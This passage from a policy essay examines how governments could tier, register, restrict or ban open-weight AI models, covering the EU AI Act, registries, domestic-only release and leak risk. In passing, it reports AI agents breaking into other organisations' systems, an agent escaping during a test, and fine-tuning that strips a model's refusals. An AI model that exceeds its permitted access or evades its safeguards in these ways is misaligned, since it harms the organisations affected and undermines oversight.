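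Özcan and colleagues show why that gap matters by describing what happens when each company grades its own models. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 the same month, and by July it scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. As the paper acknowledges, the index didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether it was, and publishing a threshold wouldn't solve that problem without someone to decide which models cross it.

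According to the paper, some future models may be too dangerous to release at any level. The paper also predicts that the levels will change, since better ways to trace copies or stop tampering might make it safe to openly release models that are too risky today.

### Derivatives that gain abilities

Officials assign a tier to the model they tested, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stresses that the evaluation does not carry over to modified versions, and that developers never hear about most of them. Some dangerous changes are accidental. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often did not detect the damage.

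Officials can't review every derivative, since Qwen alone has more than 100,000. They could require a new review only after a substantial change. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests triggers for re-evaluation. A trigger might be a large amount of further training, new training data from a sensitive field, or a much higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Compute by itself is a poor trigger. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to train a model further. That limit is about half of one per cent of the estimate for Kimi K3's original training, and Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro might well have exceeded it. But O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to their filtered models. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on that many tokens would take only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so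 somebody could train it on a large set of virology papers and stay hundreds of times below the limit.

It makes sense to put the duty on whoever changes the model and publishes the result. Alder can't foresee every use of its model, and making it answer for all derivatives would amount to a ban on open release. It should still answer for easy changes that its own tests ought to have covered, such as a cheap fine-tune that removes the model's refusals. Moving a derivative to a higher tier only affects copies that haven't been published yet. If a derivative turns out to be dangerous and is simple to make, officials can block its upload, but anyone with the original weights can still make it themselves. The useful response then is to treat the next base model of the same kind more strictly.

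### Small models with one dangerous skill

If a university group trained a virology model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the training would take 4.2 × 10²² FLOP by the usual approximation, less than 1/200 of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Compute and parameter count would both put the model in the lowest tier, regardless of its capabilities.

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold works only if models below it remain harmless and dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters. A capable virology model below the threshold would break the first condition. A developer could break the second by training a large model across many small clusters, none big enough to be monitored.

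Lowering the threshold for everyone would burden legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing power needed for several harmful campaigns with the amount that common business and academic projects use, and concluded that limits low enough to block attacks with small models would significantly disrupt many legitimate projects. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate training from 10²² FLOP, which would cover the university's virology model along with many translators and chatbots.

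A narrow rule on subject matter would work better. The university would have to submit the model because it was trained on pathogen data, and testers would look only at biology. If the model merely classifies known viruses, they could clear it quickly. If it helps design more transmissible viruses, it belongs in the top tier despite its size. Its hacking score would be irrelevant, so models need a separate tier for each kind of danger, as in DeepSeek's policy. The strictest tier should determine how the developer may publish the weights.

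### Moving a model down a tier

A restriction can also stop serving its purpose. If officials kept Alder's frontier model private because nothing as capable was public, that reason no longer applies once a rival publishes an equally capable model. This can happen quickly. Kimi K3 was the largest known open-weight model when Moonshot published it in July 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen team has since published another with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active.

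Models of similar size can differ in how dangerous they are, so officials would have to compare the rival with Alder's model on the test that put Alder's model in the top tier. If the concern was hacking, the rival must be about as good at hacking, and its mathematics score would be irrelevant. It should also cost about as much to run, and its weights must be public, since API access alone would not count.

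Alder shouldn't have to prove all this alone, as it may lack the agency's tests. A workable rule would let any developer request a new comparison and require the agency to answer within, say, 30 days. Each restriction could also expire after six months unless officials renewed it with fresh results. Otherwise, an overworked agency would have little reason to revisit old decisions, and Alder's model could remain restricted long after attackers had downloaded something better.

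Regulators need a limit on relaxing tiers, however, because a single reckless release abroad would otherwise lower the tier of every equally capable model at home. That is mostly acceptable for hacking, since attackers have the foreign model anyway and defenders gain another option. But officials could reasonably keep a model that could help cause a pandemic in the top tier even after a rival had published its equal. A second such model might be easier to run, harder to block or better documented, and even a small increase in the risk of a pandemic could outweigh the benefits of release.

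## What does registration require, and what does it achieve?

A regulator can't test or grade a model it doesn't know exists, and registration is an easy way to inform it. How much the state gains depends on what information the form requires and what else officials are allowed to do once they have it.

### What open models escape under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

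The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, lists four basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation available to the authorities on request, give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets people use, change and share the model and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Commission guidelines add a further condition, that the developer must not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that open-source developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

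The exemption makes sense because a firm that wants to understand an open model can examine it directly. The copyright duties remain, presumably because nobody can tell from the weights alone whose books the developer trained on.

None of this relief applies to a model with "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

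| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Inform firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | No | Yes |

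The case for ending the exemption is that publishing a model's weights helps a firm in Lyon understand the model but doesn't stop a criminal from using it to attack a hospital. If anything, an open model needs more testing than a closed one, since its release is permanent.

### A notice that comes before the release

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, plans its training runs in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the requirement also applies to developers of open-source models.

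The notice must include the information needed to show that the model has met the condition, which could be useful in itself. For example, if Moonshot had to notify the Commission about Kimi K3, it would have to supply the compute figure that outsiders can only estimate.

Alder can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Alder could ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, but would have to give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

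Article 52 doesn't require Alder to wait for an answer before it uploads the weights, so the notice is a registration, not a licence. The Commission's other powers make that distinction less clear. It can demand documents, test the model, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order usually follows a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

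A recall can work for a closed model, but a recall of open weights would remove little more than the copy on the developer's own page. If the Commission has serious doubts about Alder's model, it has to act between the notice and the upload. Early notice is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one, but it also gives officials a strong motive to ask Alder to delay the release. Alder might well agree, because it needs the Commission's goodwill for its next model. The Commission would then be reviewing the model in practice, without the deadline or written reasons that a proper licensing law could require.

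The notice also covers few of the models that people derive from Alder's. According to CADE, someone who modifies a model may take on the developer's duties under the guidelines if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K3, that threshold would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than the virology fine-tuning described earlier used, so the Commission would probably never hear of such fine-tuning.

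### Enforcement in late 2026

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to do so on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to its model, as Cornelißen notes.

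Lawmakers amended the Act just before enforcement began, but kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models and for the AI Office's powers over them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments, in force since July 27, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement to December 2027 or later.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could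 recall models "in extreme cases". In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Those cases also exposed a limit of the Act, which generally exempts testing done before a model's release. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers an agent that escapes during a test, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The best-known enforcement actions so far concern the behaviour of closed models, so they do not show what the Commission would do if it were notified of an open model that it considered too dangerous to publish.

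### An email about encryption

The United States once tried a much lighter notice requirement for encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover them. In the 1990s, people generally needed a licence to put strong encryption source code online where foreigners could download it. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped that requirement for publicly available code, as long as the publisher notified the government by email.

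Publishers had to send the notice to the Commerce Department and the NSA by the time they posted the code, and include either the code's internet address or a copy of it. They did not have to wait for a reply. Those who gave an address had to send another notice if the address changed, but not if only the code changed. In March 2021 the department abolished the notice for most published code and kept it only for "non-standard cryptography", roughly methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

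The clearest effect was on publishers. Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, had kept its encryption programs in a separate archive outside the United States. After taking legal advice on the new rule, it moved them into its main collection in 2002. Sending an email was practical for a volunteer project, but getting a licence for each program would not have been.

How the emails benefited the government is much less clear. There seems to be no public evidence that a notice helped officials prevent misuse, and the NSA could have found most of the code by itself. The 2021 change suggests that the department no longer thought notices about ordinary encryption were worth collecting.

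The precedent is therefore evidence that registration can be a light burden, but not that it works as a safeguard. An email sent at upload comes too late to help if the model is dangerous, and officials can learn about a new frontier model from the news. To be useful, a filing about weights has to arrive before release and include information that isn't public, such as the training compute or safety test results, which makes it a heavier burden on the developer than an email.

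### A registry that customers enforce

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national registry of this more demanding kind. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through an API or by publishing the weights. The entry would identify the developer and which parts of the model are open. It would also describe the model's size, training compute, data, general architecture and security, the results of any safety tests, and how the developer monitors use. Most of this would stay confidential.

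Their example thresholds would require registration of any model that meets one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters.
- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has been shown to make such work easier for beginners.

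The thresholds were meant to exclude every model released before 2024 and catch the next generation, but they no longer work well. Kimi K3 probably meets none of the first three conditions. It might meet the fourth because of its hacking ability, but the British and American test results were published only days before the weights. The university virology model from the previous section would fall below even the last threshold. McKernon and colleagues do expect governments to keep revising the figures and to add capability tests as the tests improve.

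To limit paperwork, the proposal would let a developer register a family of similar models together. The developer would file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. It would also check its entries twice a year.

The proposal would enforce registration mainly by barring businesses from using a model above the thresholds unless its developer had registered it. Officials would keep a searchable public list with an identifier for each model, and businesses that ignored it would face fines. The authors compare this to the American rule that employers must check that new staff are allowed to work. Developers who failed to register could also be fined a share of their turnover, but the authors expect lost sales to matter more.

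This suits open weights fairly well. A developer who gives a model away has no sales to lose, but it wants companies to adopt the model, and a bank's lawyers would not let the bank run an unregistered one. It would do little to stop criminals or private users from running unregistered models, and the authors concede that prosecuting members of the public would waste money. Derivatives would be harder to handle, because a bank that downloads a fine-tuned copy under a new name may not know which model family it belongs to, or whether the change was large enough to need its own registration.

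The same mechanism could turn registration into a requirement for permission. If officials left Alder's filing unanswered for three months, no law-abiding company could use Alder's model during that time, even though officials had not rejected the filing. The obvious remedy is to issue the identifier automatically when Alder submits a complete form. Officials who later found a problem would have to use some other power and defend that decision openly.

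### Rewards for disclosure

A government can also offer developers possible protection from liability in return for information. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion to guide courts in disputes involving AI. One clause covers developers who provide, free and as open source, some of the "code modules" needed to develop AI software. If somebody else's use of a module infringes another person's rights, courts may find the developer not liable, provided the developer has publicly stated what the module does and its safety risks. The lawyer 游 (2026) quotes the clause in full in *最高院出台新规*.

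The protection is uncertain because courts "may" grant it but don't have to, and the clause mentions code modules but not weights. Under a separate sentence, courts are to give open-source developers "appropriate" relief after considering the licence and its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. *开源创新能有多大容错空间* (孙, 2026) reports that Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, said the rule does not completely exempt open-source release from liability.

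游 checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a Qwen model and found general disclaimers but no description of functions or risks. He doubts these disclaimers would be enough and expects developers to update their terms. However, the clause requires developers to state the risks publicly, but not necessarily in the licence. A court might accept a technical report or the description that accompanies a download. The word "free" may be a bigger problem, since some recent Chinese licences set extra terms for large commercial users.

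This approach needs no registry and no staff to read filings, because a judge looks at the disclosure only when somebody sues. The public can also read the disclosure. But the approach gives Alder little reason to investigate dangers it doesn't already know about, and the incentive is only as strong as the threat of a lawsuit. For example, victims of a hacking gang in another country are unlikely to sue Alder in a Chinese court.

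The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes a different reward, protection from the antitrust law that limits cooperation between competitors. American laboratories want this protection from Congress so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The paper would limit it to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

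The proposal is closer to voluntary licensing than to registration, because a participating laboratory could not count a model towards its promise until the model passed testing. It would reward developers for publishing, whereas the Chinese opinion rewards them for being candid about what they publish. It would not affect companies that already publish weights and have no interest in antitrust protection. Its strength is that it would give the leading closed laboratories, which have the most capable models, a reason to submit open versions for testing.

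### Burdens, anonymity and unread forms

The burden on small developers depends mostly on the thresholds. Few start-ups train models with 10²⁵ FLOP, and those that do can presumably afford to file a notice, though the Act's risk assessments cost far more. The risk is that rules will apply to much smaller models, or that forms will require information a small team doesn't have. For example, an open developer can say little about how it monitors use after release, because it can't see most of that use.

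European lawmakers recently weighed the burden of a different filing requirement. The Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified the form, according to the law firm Cooley. That was a reasonable compromise, because officials can't use a register to find false exemption claims if it leaves out everyone who claims an exemption.

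Anonymous publishers would be harder to register. McKernon and colleagues would require each developer to have a legally recognisable entity, which a volunteer working under a pseudonym may not have. Some people have good reasons to hide their names, and businesses would lose access to any of their models that met the registration thresholds. A registry could let any company that wants to use such a model register it and answer questions about it. People who hide because they expect their model to cause harm would still not register, so the registry would at best show officials which models nobody had been willing to vouch for.

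Filings may also go unread. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

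A registration form has some use even if nobody reads it when it is filed. It gives officials a person to call in an emergency and commits the developer to statements they can check later. But most of that benefit comes after something has gone wrong, so for open models, someone has to read the filing before the developer uploads the weights. Only a handful of releases set records each year, so even a small office could read those filings in advance if it left the others until it needed them.

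### Does registration grow into licensing?

Critics fear that registration will become a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they reject licensing for now because safety tests are too immature. Yet their list of later uses for a registry includes licensing, tiered access and compulsory off switches for the most capable models. The fear therefore has some basis, although a government could also introduce licences without a registry.

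American encryption policy first required licences, then only notices, and then neither for most published code. China may move from registration to licences, as its October draft proposes, though licences for open releases would be automatic. The EU's chemicals law, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent, permanently combines registration with authorisation. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, but need authorisation only for substances of high concern.

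The chemicals law is close to what supporters of release tiers want, and it suggests that registration can remain light for most products even when some face stricter rules. Legislators could help keep AI registration light by writing into law that a complete filing takes effect on receipt and that officials may delay a release only under a separate power, with a deadline and written reasons. A later government could change that law, but it would have to do so in public. A less visible risk is that the law stays the same but officials let developers know, filing by filing, which releases they would rather not see.

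## Can weights be released inside one country only?

Anyone in the world can download a file from an open web page, so posting weights on one can't work as a domestic-only release. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when its export controls covered strong encryption that Americans were free to use at home. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached foreign users even though people had uploaded it only to American sites, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015).

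Netscape offered two versions of its early web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. According to a book published by Packt, people copied the strong version to European sites. Others wrote software that switched on the strong encryption already present in the weak version. A developer that trained some abilities out of a model before publishing it abroad could have the same problem, since fine-tuning can restore them.

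Kehl and colleagues write that under the export controls on encryption, many companies couldn't afford to make two versions of their products, so American customers often got the weak encryption meant for export. A developer that found domestic-only release too expensive might likewise offer its strongest model only through an API.

### Four ways to keep the files at home

A developer can either check everyone who receives the files or let people use the model without giving them files they can copy. The first two arrangements in the table rely on checking recipients, and the other two rely on not handing out copyable files.

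| Arrangement | Who holds the files | How a leak would be noticed | What users keep of the benefits of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download after an identity check | Every verified user, perhaps many thousands | Usually only when the files appear in public | Private use, fine-tuning and research, but not free sharing |
| Contract with named users | Perhaps dozens or hundreds of organisations | Through audits and access logs, or when the files appear in public | The same, for the organisations chosen |
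| Approved domestic clouds | The developer and a few cloud companies | Through records of unusually large transfers | Fine-tuning and some research, but no offline use |
| Sealed hardware on the user's premises | The user, but only in encrypted form | Through a tamper alarm or a missing machine | Private and offline use, with whatever fine-tuning the maker allows |

An internet address gives only a rough location, and someone abroad can connect through a computer inside the country. To limit a release to domestic users, Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, would therefore need to see identity documents. It would also need to know whether a foreign student living in the country counts as a domestic user. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's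 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that citizens and lawful residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

An American encryption rule shows how a law could regulate such downloads. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, putting certain encryption software online counts as an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include checking that a foreign requester's address doesn't belong to a government, warning downloaders about export controls, and making them confirm that the software isn't for a government user. These steps are clear, and a publisher can automate them all at little cost. Domestic-only release would need much stricter checks, because a foreign official could use a private address and falsely confirm, and the rule lets most other foreigners download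 the software anyway.

Alder could make leaks easier to trace by slightly changing a few weights in each copy, so that it could match a leaked file to the person who received it. But a careful leaker could find the marks by comparing two copies, or blur them by training the model a little further. The marks also wouldn't help if a foreign intelligence agency stole the files and kept them to itself.

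Alder can impose stricter terms on named users. It can require a bank to keep the weights on isolated machines, log who opens them and pay damages for a leak, and it can sue the bank if necessary. The bank's foreign staff complicate this. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned American companies that deemed-export rules might apply even to foreign employees who reached a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool. For domestic-only release, restricting only the foreign staff who can copy the files would make more sense, because a foreign cashier who uses the bank's chatbot never receives the weights.

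On an approved cloud, customers would rent machines with the weights already loaded. They could fine-tune the model, and researchers could record its internal calculations if the cloud company allowed it. Even heavily compressed, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a customer limited to sending out 10 gigabytes a day would need 140 days to copy it. The cloud company's own staff may not face that limit. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes 2011 guidance under which a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign technicians who can access a customer's controlled data. A domestic-only rule would have to specify who inside the cloud company may handle the weights.

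With sealed hardware, a hospital would get a machine that stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them only inside protected chips. The hospital's data would never leave the building. But a foreign agency that got hold of one machine could spend months trying to open it. Alder could make the machine check in every day and stop working if it missed a check-in, but then the hospital couldn't use it offline, which is one of the main reasons to want the weights on site.

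### How the first LLaMA weights leaked

On February 24, 2023, Meta tried releasing the weights of its first LLaMA model to vetted researchers, who had to apply and accept a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The largest version had 65 billion weights. Meta promised to decide on access case by case, and accepted applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry around the world.

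On March 3 someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to each other, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Meta didn't deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it defended its approach and said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process." Meta sent takedown requests, but the torrent was already spreading.

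Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained an identifier unique to the leaker, and that Meta didn't appear to have acted on it after several days. If so, the identifier may have helped to find a suspect, but it didn't deter or contain the leak.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the company should have expected the model to spread (US Senate letter, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted research environment instead. Either would have kept the files with Meta but would have prevented some of the research it wanted to encourage.

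LLaMA's release tested the same mechanism as a domestic-only release, though it wasn't limited to one country, because each approved researcher got the complete files and only a promise kept them private. It is fairly weak evidence about a stricter scheme, because a researcher who broke Meta's terms risked little, while someone who broke an export control law could go to prison.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

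In June 2026 the US government tried to bar foreign nationals from using a hosted service. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued the order described earlier, which banned access by foreign nationals. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

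The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos. His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. A week later, Mythos was still available only to some American organisations, according to The Straits Times. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's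 Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity.

In those 18 days, Anthropic cut off every user, trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and then let users back in group by group. It could do this because the weights had stayed on computers it controlled or rented.

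The episode shows that it is hard to sort users by nationality immediately and at scale, though it is sometimes taken as proof that nobody can do it at all. Anthropic had to comply at once for a service that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. A developer planning a domestic-only download could spend a week checking each applicant and would need to check each one only once. But it would have only one chance to get the answer right, while a service can check again at every login. Lutnick's list suggests that it would be easier to approve organisations and let them answer for their staff.

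Export law applies more clearly to model weights than to services, even though services are easier to control. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, and the Commerce Department has said in the past that having potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. According to Harvard Law Review, it is therefore a considerable stretch to call a chatbot's answers a release of the model, but access to the weights probably is one. China's October draft makes a similar distinction by leaving API access outside its controls. A domestic-only rule for weights would thus have a firmer basis in export law than the June order did, at least for transfers abroad. The basis is less certain for access by foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and a developer could argue that weights resemble it.

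### How leak risk grows with the number of holders

One leak is enough to make a domestic-only release worldwide, so the chance that matters is the chance that anybody leaks. If each holder has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, each keeps them safe with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders act independently, all *n* of them keep the weights safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

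1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the result for one year. The values of *p* are illustrations, not measurements.

| Holders | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 1,000 holders who are each 99.9% reliable, a leak within the year is more likely than not. To keep the yearly risk below 10%, Alder could have at most 105 such holders.

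A restriction may not need to last a year, however. If somebody else will publish an equally capable model in five months, as has been typical for hacking, Alder only has to prevent a leak until then. The risk of a leak over five months is about 34% with 1,000 holders and 4% with 100. Domestic-only release to a small group could therefore provide a useful delay, but release to the general public almost certainly couldn't.

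The LLaMA leak suggests that a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking per person is too optimistic for loosely vetted users. If Meta had approved 1,000 researchers and each had that chance, the probability of a leak in the first week would have been only about 2%. Meta may have been unlucky, but it seems more likely that the researchers it approved had a higher than 0.1% yearly chance of leaking.

The formula also assumes that leaks by different holders are independent, which is often false. Many holders would probably run the model with the same software, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could steal the weights from any of them. Choosing fewer holders reduces Alder's risk from careless individuals but not from a shared flaw, so such a flaw matters most for small groups. For example, a 5% yearly chance of one would raise the risk for ten holders from 1% to about 6%, but for 1,000 holders only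 from 63% to 65%.

Holders also differ in how careful they are. One holder with a 5% chance of leaking the weights adds about as much risk as 50 holders with a 0.1% chance each, and a foreign intelligence agency would look for the careless one. If its first target was too difficult, the agency would move on to the next, so the attempts would not be independent. It would also try harder to get a more valuable model, so a value of *p* estimated from ordinary software could be far too low for the strongest model.

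Holders are also easy to undercount. A contract may name 100 organisations, but if each has 20 administrators who can copy the files, 2,000 people could leak them. If each person has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is 86%, whereas counting only the organisations would give 10%. On an approved cloud, *n* is the number of technicians with access to the weights, however many customers there are. This is the main security advantage of using an approved cloud.

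### Open release or a domestic licence?

Strictly speaking, none of these arrangements is open release, because each keeps some people from downloading the weights. The identity-checked download comes closest. The companies that signed Nvidia's open letter value open weights because organisations can control their own data, adapt models to their needs and deploy them wherever their business requires. A verified domestic user could control their data and adapt the model as freely as with any open model, but could deploy it only within the country.

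Users would lose the right to pass the model on. Alder therefore couldn't use the MIT licence, which allows redistribution. A start-up couldn't put the model in a phone app, because every customer would then receive the weights, and it couldn't post its fine-tuned version for other developers to improve. A national website open only to verified users would restore some of this sharing, but more people would then hold the weights, which would raise the risk of a leak.

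A release in this tier is therefore hard to keep both open and domestic. If Alder gives everyone in the country access to the weights, they will probably soon be available everywhere. If it limits access to few enough people that a leak is unlikely, it is licensing a closed model to chosen customers. That can still be worthwhile, for instance to give hospitals and power companies time to repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model. But an approved cloud or sealed hardware would often serve them just as well, and fewer people could copy the weights.

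A domestic-only release also requires someone to choose who can have the weights. The government's decision to let only "trusted" organisations use Mythos drew complaints that the selection was unfair and opaque, according to The Express Tribune. The same complaints could arise over weights, and a start-up left off the list would have no other lawful way to get them. A government that wants this tier should treat it as a licensing system, with published eligibility conditions, a deadline for answering applicants, and an end date for the restriction.

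## How could a ban be enforced when files can be copied?

A ban on an open-weight model could mean any of three rules. A publication ban stops a developer from uploading the weights. A business ban stops companies from hosting or using weights that are already public. A possession ban makes it an offence for anybody to keep a copy. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement one. A government can probably enforce a publication ban against its own developers and a business ban against most large companies, but it has little hope of enforcing a possession ban.

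Khawam argues that export controls can still work on published weights, but only if they target the people or firms through which a regulator can limit access. An order to the developer is useful only before the weights are uploaded. After that, officials have to deal with whoever stores the files, rents out the computers or uses the model.

### The developer

A model is easiest to stop at the company that made it, and the United States already has a quick way to do this, at least on paper. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. According to Harvard Law Review, the June 2026 order to Anthropic was one of these letters. The department sent it in secret and without warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic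 could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone, and that they had in effect set up a licensing regime. The department would probably have to narrow its exemption for published technology before it could use such a letter against an upload of weights.

Fines alone might not deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. According to Compute Law Blog, the maximum civil penalty under American export rules is $374,474 per violation. The law allows twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, but a free download has no obvious value. If an upload counts as one violation, such a company could easily pay the fine. If every foreign download counts separately, a thousand downloads could bring fines of $374 million. Deliberate violations are also crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

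Nearly all developers would comply, because few companies can train such a model, officials know who they are, and the government can reach their offices, bank accounts and chips. A thief or a disloyal employee could still leak the weights, and a developer that objected strongly enough could move abroad before training its next model. But attackers are most likely to get an equally capable model from somebody in another country who publishes one.

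### Sites that share models

After a model's weights are published, the most useful company to approach is Hugging Face. It describes itself as based in the United States and France (Hugging Face, 2024), so governments on both sides of the Atlantic can give it orders. It can also act quickly when it chooses to. In 2022, a user uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Hugging Face first disabled the online demonstration and one-click deployment, then blocked all access to the model, although it had no content policy covering such a case at the time.

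For a Chinese model, the American government could try the supply-chain power it used against Kaspersky. It could also make hosts liable for security breaches, as the halted draft order on hosting would have done. Hosts would presumably obey a ban on a named model. If they were liable for breaches, they might also remove many harmless models, because they can't predict which upload will lead to a lawsuit.

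A ban on one model also has to cover its derivatives. If the model were Qwen, Hugging Face would have to look through more than 100,000 derivatives. Many uploaders name the model they started from, and the site could compare weights to find fine-tuned copies whose uploaders don't name it.

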